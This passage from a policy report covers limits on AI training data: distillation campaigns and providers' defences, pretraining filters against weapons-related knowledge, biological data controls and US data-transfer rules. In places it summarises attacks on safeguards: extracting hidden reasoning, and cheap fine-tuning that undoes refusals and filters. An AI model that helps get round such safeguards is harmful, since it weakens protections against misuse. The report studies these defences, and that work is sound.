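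Leading developers now use distillation mainly as one step in a longer process. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra writes that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in capability. Zyphra still prefers to get examples from models rather than human experts because models are vastly cheaper. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on outputs from China's Kimi K2.5. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that distillation helps most with skills for which a company has no training process of its own.

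### Copying style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the trained models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming. They had learned to sound confident and well organised while getting the facts wrong.

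Even then, narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled one factual test, the student models scored close to ChatGPT on that test. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations to the training data.

Since 2023, base models have improved greatly, and developers have learned to use reasoning traces and check the results. A student model that has already learned the mathematics can improve a lot by training on examples of how a teacher model applies it. This fits the finding in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) that the base model matters most, but the paper's general pessimism about imitation is now out of date.

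A student model can still pick up its teacher's style without matching its accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested a 600-million-parameter student that summarised and classified articles. Distillation closed 58 percent of the gap between student and teacher in summary quality, but only about a third in classification. The student's summaries became more specific, but on short articles it sometimes made up the details.

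### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on real data, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that the models gradually lose information about the real data, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Rare information is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model trains on 10,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance none of those documents mentions the disease. If that happens, no later model in the chain can learn about it.

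In practice, developers usually keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers kept the real data and added each round of synthetic data to it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that developers may need fresh real data in every round. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" for different problems, from ever-growing errors to a loss of variety.

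Kang's experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic data. Rephrased text caused no sign of model collapse, but mixtures that included model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns predicted for collapse. Niklaus's team found that model-written text can quickly lose variety. When they asked a Qwen model for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another model followed instructions less closely and often left solutions unfinished, but its text was more varied, and models trained on it performed better.

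A government shouldn't count on collapse to weaken a restricted developer, because the developer can mix old crawls or a public web corpus into every new dataset. Collapse is a more serious risk in a subject where the developer has no real documents.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Pure imitation tends to leave a student somewhat below its teacher, as in the R1 results. A student can go further if its training adds information that the teacher lacks, such as an answer key. R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems on a typical attempt, but 90.0 percent at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who keeps only the correct attempts can build a dataset that is better than the teacher's usual work, though it may include some lucky guesses.

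Reinforcement learning after distillation is another way for a student model to surpass its teacher. DeepSeek expected it to improve its distilled models substantially but left that experiment to others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes a method for students that are stronger than their teacher. The student copies only how reinforcement learning changed the teacher's behaviour, so it avoids taking on the teacher's other limits.

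Sources disagree on whether distilled models match the originals. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. That example does not show how much distillation contributed to GLM 5.1's skills. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that the company needs better algorithms or data of its own to overtake the rival.

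### When a model can stand in for restricted data

Withholding a dataset is much less effective once a strong model trained on it is available. A rival can ask the model to explain the subject, solve problems or rate answers, and train a new model on the results. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) warns that the original model may reproduce parts of its proprietary training data, which then pass to the new one. Companies try to block such use of their APIs, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Chinese developers favour open models, and DW reported in July 2026 that they were only a few months behind American developers. Restrictions on general knowledge, worked solutions in mathematics and ordinary code may therefore give only a short lead.

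Models are a poor substitute for several other kinds of data.

- Facts that the teacher never learned, such as the contents of an unpublished archive or events after its training. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer on 20 percent of the subjects in its source articles, but on 67 percent of other Wikipedia subjects. When it did answer, its precision fell from 82 to 62 percent.
- Records of what people or physical systems actually did, such as payments, patient histories and laboratory measurements. A model can invent plausible records, but they reflect its existing beliefs.
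- Expert judgment on work that no program can grade reliably. A developer can generate a thousand legal memos cheaply but may not know which to keep.
- Skills that no available teacher has. The first developer to reach a new level needs human experts, reinforcement learning or both.

Even a specialised archive may be partly replaceable. The SYNTH team adapted its 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications and had another model grade its answers to 50 questions. The average grade was 27.8 before the adaptation, 58.7 after training on rewritten Wikipedia articles, and 67.8 when the training also included technical standards. The rewritten Wikipedia articles alone provided about three quarters of the gain, so withholding the standards would have prevented only the remaining quarter.

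## Stopping rivals from training on a model's outputs

A developer can distil a rival's closed model only while it has access to the model's answers. The company that runs the model can cut off that access, because it decides who gets an account, how much each answer shows and when to close the account.

Distillers seem to want answers from the newest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax that was under way when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to it.

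A provider cannot take back answers that a user has already saved, even by closing the user's account. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model.

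### The defences and what they cost honest users

| Defence | How it works | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Customers agree not to train competing models on outputs | Start-ups and researchers may not know which projects count as competing |
| Customer and location checks | The provider verifies accounts and refuses some countries | Paperwork and delay, and no service at all for harmless users in those countries |
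| Traffic analysis | Software looks for large volumes of similar, coordinated requests | Closer monitoring, and a risk that a large but legitimate job triggers a ban |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Customers see the answer and at most a summary of the working | Errors are harder to trace |
| Altered answers | The provider makes its answers to suspected distillers less useful for training | A wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and may never find out |

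Terms of use cannot simply forbid distillation, because many customers do it with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell tools for it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that preventing harmful distillation while allowing legitimate uses is particularly hard because both use the same technique.

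Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers had most often exploited. Those checks burden students and small companies, which have the least time for them. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access.

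Altering a model's answers seems the most troubling defence for ordinary customers, because someone who gets a slightly worse legal memo may just rely on it, while a blocked customer can complain. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtle changes to answers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

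The most valuable output for a rival to train on is often the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese news summary of an Anthropic announcement, reports a test of this. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of the benefit the summaries removed.

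Anthropic protects this reasoning in three ways.

- It limits how customers can reuse the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026, for example, can't edit the conversation history of some newer models.
- Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests.

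Some developers have had to update their software as a result. If the false-positive rate applies to each legitimate request, a customer who sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked and would still be charged for them.

Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. If a million tokens sold for $10, each trillion would bring in $10 million, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. A smaller provider might find it harder to turn such customers away.

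Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure can cover only the harvesting that Anthropic detects. Even a large cut may leave enough data to be useful. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cutting a campaign of that size by 90 to 99 percent would leave between 230,000 and 2.3 million exchanges, while the s1 experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* also warns that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student model is trained further.

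OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests and action against coordinated campaigns. The company bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the attacks, so real attackers could succeed more often.

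O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because users pay for it and need it when an AI agent runs a long task unsupervised. The first sign that the agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, and users who can't see it may notice only after the agent has deleted a database. Summaries preserve some of this warning, but users have to trust that they include the relevant step.

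### The record of distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners.

Anthropic counted exchanges, which are hard to compare with other training data, so the table converts them to tokens by assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange, a guess for illustration. It then compares the result with the 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the open model Olmo 3.

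| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Estimated tokens | Relative to Olmo 3's post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 0.75 billion | 2% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 17 billion | 38% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | 65 billion | 144% |

DeepSeek's share looks too small to explain a leading model's abilities, though a few well-chosen examples can still teach a narrow skill. MiniMax's volume could have supplied a large part of a model's post-training data, but the count may include requests that were never used for training, since MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding product to develop its own software, according to the US agencies' advisory.

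The September 2026 advisory extends the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies report that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

That last claim goes further than the published evidence. The advisory lists teacher models and the skills taken from them, but it doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. It also says DeepSeek used distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the other teachers on the list also came out after R1's first release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later, which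 may explain part of the mismatch.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its November report describes distillation spreading from academic experiments to mainstream industry, with companies selling software that automates the process. Much of this activity was open. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

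### What the accused say, and how much distillation explains

US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the documents, and Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer its later questions about delayed models. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining. If that is right, DeepSeek collected some of OpenAI's outputs through ordinary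 web crawling, which account bans cannot prevent.

The US official told Reuters that Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes most distillation as fairly benign work in which a model cleans and refines data the developer already has, a job that many companies' models can do.

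DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason in mathematics without worked solutions, which supports the view that distillation is one factor among several. Distillation may still have contributed a great deal to MiniMax's coding agents, even if it contributed little to DeepSeek's reasoning.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the stronger view because it competes with the companies it accuses. It has also long supported export controls on chips, and it argues that rapid Chinese progress makes those controls look ineffective even though much of that progress comes from American models. Outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind its accusations.

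### Whether the safeguards have slowed anyone

Until late 2026, the evidence that these defences worked came mainly from the companies that built them. A Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), adds some evidence from the rivals' side. Two anonymous people said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

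A separate US measure makes the delay harder to interpret. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that anyone supplying such chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

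Z.AI had already moved its target from November to the end of the year, and the chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, can explain little of that delay of one or two months. The safeguards therefore account for some part of it. The possible further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, would come from the chip rule.

Even this estimate depends on one anonymous person, who may find it easier to blame American companies than Z.AI's own engineers. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, and training a model that large can easily run late for ordinary technical reasons.

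Z.AI also kept releasing models. On 23 November it launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 has set back Z.AI's capabilities less than the length of the delay would suggest.

A developer slowed by safeguards on some models can switch to distilling others, as Moonshot reportedly did. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company, who told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot then reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta. The same report predicts that the time between Moonshot's major releases could double to a year or more, but this assumes that the company loses all access to computing power abroad, so it is not evidence about distillation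 defences.

A single provider can cause some delay, but a lasting restriction needs every provider with a comparable model to take part. In October, Anthropic asked other companies to do so. Each has a reason to hold back, because defences cost money and distillers are paying customers. The US agencies recommend that providers share intelligence, which would help them recognise campaigns spread over several services but would not make a reluctant provider turn away the revenue.

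### The legal options

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so a provider has to base any legal claim on how the distiller got the outputs or what it did with them.

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. But the provider has to prove who was behind an account and then collect damages from a company in China. The terms also don't bind someone who finds the outputs on a public website. US copyright law may also limit such contracts. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed claims by the social network X against a scraping company, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

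Copyright gives AI companies even less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, which leaves much of what a model writes without copyright. If a user contributes enough to earn a copyright, it normally belongs to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in outputs to the customer.

Trade-secret law may fit better. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and it forbids obtaining that information by improper means such as misrepresentation. A model's hidden reasoning could qualify as secret, though answers that any customer can read hardly do. The law may still cover copying such answers on a large scale. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to copy millions of quotes from an insurance website could amount to misappropriation, even though any visitor could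 ask for a single quote. A distiller would argue that the law permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

Claims based on hacking look weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their own exchanges with the model, without breaking the reasoning's encryption, compromising a database or reaching stored user conversations.

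Some politicians want to punish the companies directly. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) describes H.R. 8283, a bill in the House of Representatives that would have the Secretary of State identify organisations involved in unauthorised extraction. A government committee would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to anyone on that list.

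The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it, and OpenAI was still calling for legislation on 20 November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Listing Chinese developers specifically for distillation was also still a proposal in mid-November.

Adding a company to the Entity List would probably do more to punish distillation than to prevent it. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, yet the US agencies accuse the company of having distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026. American providers already refuse Chinese customers, so a listing would mainly add restrictions on a company's purchases of chips and software. That might deter Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a start-up already cut off from American suppliers.

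### The objection about American developers' own data

American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking, and critics see little difference when a Chinese company trains on those models' answers. Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. OpenAI has defended itself against the *New York Times* by arguing that a model extracts patterns and does not republish text. The same argument would apply equally to a student model trained on GPT-6's answers.

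AI companies can reply that their customers accepted a contract and that the distillers used fraudulent accounts. Both points matter legally, and deception is a good reason to close an account. But many websites' terms forbid crawling, and Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. A company that wants courts to enforce its terms against distillers will find it awkward to dismiss a publisher's terms.

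Anthropic also argues that distilled models can have dangerous skills without comparable safeguards, and it accuses Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. This is a stronger argument than ownership for restricting outputs about hacking or biology, and it applies no matter who owned the original training data. It does little to justify a ban on distilling translation or spreadsheet skills, because distilling those mainly threatens a company's sales.

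### Open-weight teachers

None of these defences applies to an open-weight model, because users can run it on their own computers without an account that the developer could close. The US agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used as teachers. OpenAI released it for download in 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use.

Providers can at most make a rival learn from the best open model instead of the best closed one. Since leading open models are only a few months behind, completely blocking training on closed models' outputs would probably delay a capable developer by a few months at most, and less in areas where it can use reinforcement learning. The delay could be longer for skills where open models lag furthest.

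A successful distiller can shorten that delay for everyone else. Moonshot and Z.AI publish the parameters of many of their models, so other developers may soon be able to distill any skills that either company takes from Claude from a free model. A provider that blocks many small distillers but misses one large open-weight developer may therefore gain very little time.

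## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

Some developers restrict their own training data to keep a dangerous skill out of a model. They worry most about knowledge that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Companies train models to refuse requests for this knowledge, but it stays in the parameters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. A model never trained on the relevant documents has much less to reveal. It is hard to find those documents among hundreds of millions without also removing the biology and chemistry that honest users need.

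### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a typical filter for biological hazards.

1. The blocklist is a list of technical terms. A language model extracted 6,178 of them from about 15,000 biology papers. Any document with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, passes without further checks.
2. The classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous.
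3. The threshold is the score above which the developer removes a document.

The whole process added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5 percent of the documents used in the final stage of pretraining, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2 percent.

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which one in a thousand is hazardous. O'Brien's blocklist caught 98.2 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set and flagged 8.42 percent of all pretraining documents. The table applies those two rates, along with assumed error rates for the classifier, to this corpus.

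| Filter | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 18,000 | 83 million |
| Blocklist, then a classifier with a low threshold (catches 99%, wrongly flags 20%) | 28,000 | 17 million |
| Blocklist, then a classifier with a high threshold (catches 95%, wrongly flags 5%) | 67,000 | 4.2 million |

Hazardous documents are so rare that each of these filters removes mostly harmless ones. Adding the classifier with the high threshold keeps 79 million more useful documents but lets through another 49,000 hazardous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many hazardous documents a model needs to learn the subject, which nobody knows for a large model.

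### Two experiments from 2025

O'Brien's team ran an ablation with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they made a version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that hides the choices. Guessing scores 25 percent on both of these versions.

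| Filter | Documents removed (main stage, final stage) | Hazard test, choices shown | Hazard test, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final stage | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the prompt omitted the answer choices, and they lost almost no general ability. The higher general average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

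The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text broke those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore still use whatever is online, although a person with the same tool could find it too.

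Anthropic tested a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic calls this 2.9-point drop a 33 percent reduction because it is a third of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model's score exceeded chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model did so little better than guessing that the result is a poor guide to what filtering would do to a frontier model. The study also did not test fine-tuning.

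The study's more useful lesson is that a developer should train a model on the filtered data before trusting a classifier's accuracy score. Of six classifiers, the one that best identified hazardous documents in a test set needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to double-check documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. The resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained without any filter. The test score was probably misleading because the test documents, which a model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

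### Larger models and later fine-tuning

Filtering appears to work better as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained without medical words and phrases did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

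Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, for subjects including virology and cybersecurity. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge and so lose more when it is removed.

Both studies also show that filtering depends heavily on good labels. Rathi and Radford found that a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. When Roland's team left half the documents unlabelled, the filtered models learned the subjects meant to be removed about as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training.

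The evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The researchers estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost under $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

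Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, needed even less fine-tuning data. Their filtered model of 1 billion parameters matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. Periodically training the model to predict medical text badly raised the amount needed to 2.1 million tokens, or about 20 books. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance O'Brien's team measured may not come from the missing information.

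Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien's questions test knowledge of particular facts. Still, even 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is cheap, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, though they expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, about 2,500 times Maiwald's computing bill, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

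The largest model of known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1/400 as many as Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### Controlling biological data at the source

If data is the attacker's main expense, governments can try to keep the most dangerous data from spreading. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), by an overlapping group, sets out five levels that sort pathogen data by how much they would probably add to a model's dangerous capabilities, with access rules that tighten at each level.

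Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours tiered access. She considers it an open question whether the rules should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. The protein experiments offer some evidence for narrow rules, because removing some families of viruses from the training data of Maiwald's 650-million-parameter models had little effect on their performance on other families. Narrow rules would therefore leave most research unaffected, but they would protect only against the families they cover.

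The United States already restricts some biomedical data in this way. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled-access repositories. Researchers elsewhere must apply and agree to conditions of use. The rule shows that a government can run such a system, but it does more for privacy and national security than for keeping pathogen knowledge out of models, because the repositories mostly hold Americans' genetic and health records.

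Extending that system to pathogen data would take some administrative work. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) describes US agencies' data-use agreements as incompatible and proposes a single tiered framework. Controlled data can still be useful to science, since the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can be easy to find and reuse even when access is restricted.

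New experimental data are much easier to control than published text, because a laboratory's unreleased measurements may exist on a single server. An outsider can't recreate them by crawling the web or prompting a model, and repeating the experiments takes money, equipment and skilled staff. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Funders can set conditions before the experiments start. But a single public release ends control over the data, so officials have to decide on access before publication.

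### Objections and replies

Much hazardous biological knowledge is also useful, so filtering it out may hinder vaccine developers. Access controls could do the same, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the proposed data levels. In January 2020, vaccine developers around the world started work from a viral genome that scientists in China had put online. Governments could add an emergency exemption to the rules, but they would need to agree in advance on who can invoke it and how quickly.

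Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version of a model and vetted users a complete one. Training several versions of a large model is expensive, so Roland's team built a single model that keeps each sensitive subject in a separate module. The developer can switch a module off, or delete it before releasing the parameters. The team's 800-million-parameter model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models at about a fifth of the training cost. The team accepts that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily.

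A related objection is that filtering can be used for censorship. *Position* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing what they filter and why, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that they often don't disclose even how much data they removed.

Capable models may also infer what a filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities could then identify the city as Paris. The 2026 experiments are evidence against this kind of inference, since larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects, but all of those models were too weak to reason through a hard scientific problem.

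Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend may reverse for very capable models, which might learn a subject from a few documents that the filter missed or from examples they find by searching. They argue that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would make misuse easier for a monitor to spot. This kind of monitoring works only when a company runs the model for its users, so it doesn't cover open-weight models run on private computers.

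The most serious objection is that filtering affects only the models whose developers choose to do it. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2025) notes that O'Brien had seen little about data filtering from developers of open models, the models whose other safeguards are easiest to remove. Developers who do filter may have aims other than removing hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. An attacker can also switch to an unfiltered open model of similar ability.

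O'Brien's method added so little computation that expense is a poor excuse for not filtering, and a government could require filtering of developers under its jurisdiction. Shared corpora such as FineWeb could also be filtered, so that everyone who downloads them gets the cleaned version, though *Position* warns that developers may not know what is missing. Access controls on new experimental data affect the most developers, since even those who refuse to filter cannot train on measurements that a laboratory never released, but these controls do not cover the papers and sequences already online.

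## Applying cross-border data transfer law to training data

Governments already restrict who abroad may receive some unpublished data, especially records about their own citizens. Lawmakers in the United States, China and the European Union wrote these rules mainly to protect privacy and national security, not to slow anyone's AI development, so the rules cover only some training data.

### The US Data Security Program

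The Data Security Program is a Department of Justice rule (28 CFR Part 202) that bars or restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed on 6 October. The department's *Data Security* page describes the program as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the threats. But the rule's preamble, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), is mostly about espionage, blackmail and the tracking of officials, and discusses AI mainly as a way to make stolen or purchased records easier to exploit.

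The rule applies when an American gives a "covered person" access to the data. Covered persons include companies based in a country of concern, foreign companies at least half owned by them, their employees abroad, and foreigners who live in those countries. The rule's requirements depend on the deal.

- Selling or licensing the data, which the rule calls data brokerage, is prohibited. So is any covered deal that gives access to bulk human genetic data.
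- Vendor, employment and investment agreements are allowed if the American company meets federal security requirements, commissions a yearly audit and keeps records for ten years. A US bank that wants a data scientist living in China to build an AI assistant from customers' records would have to do all this.

Each type of data has its own threshold, counted over the preceding 12 months.

| Data | Rule applies above |
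|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

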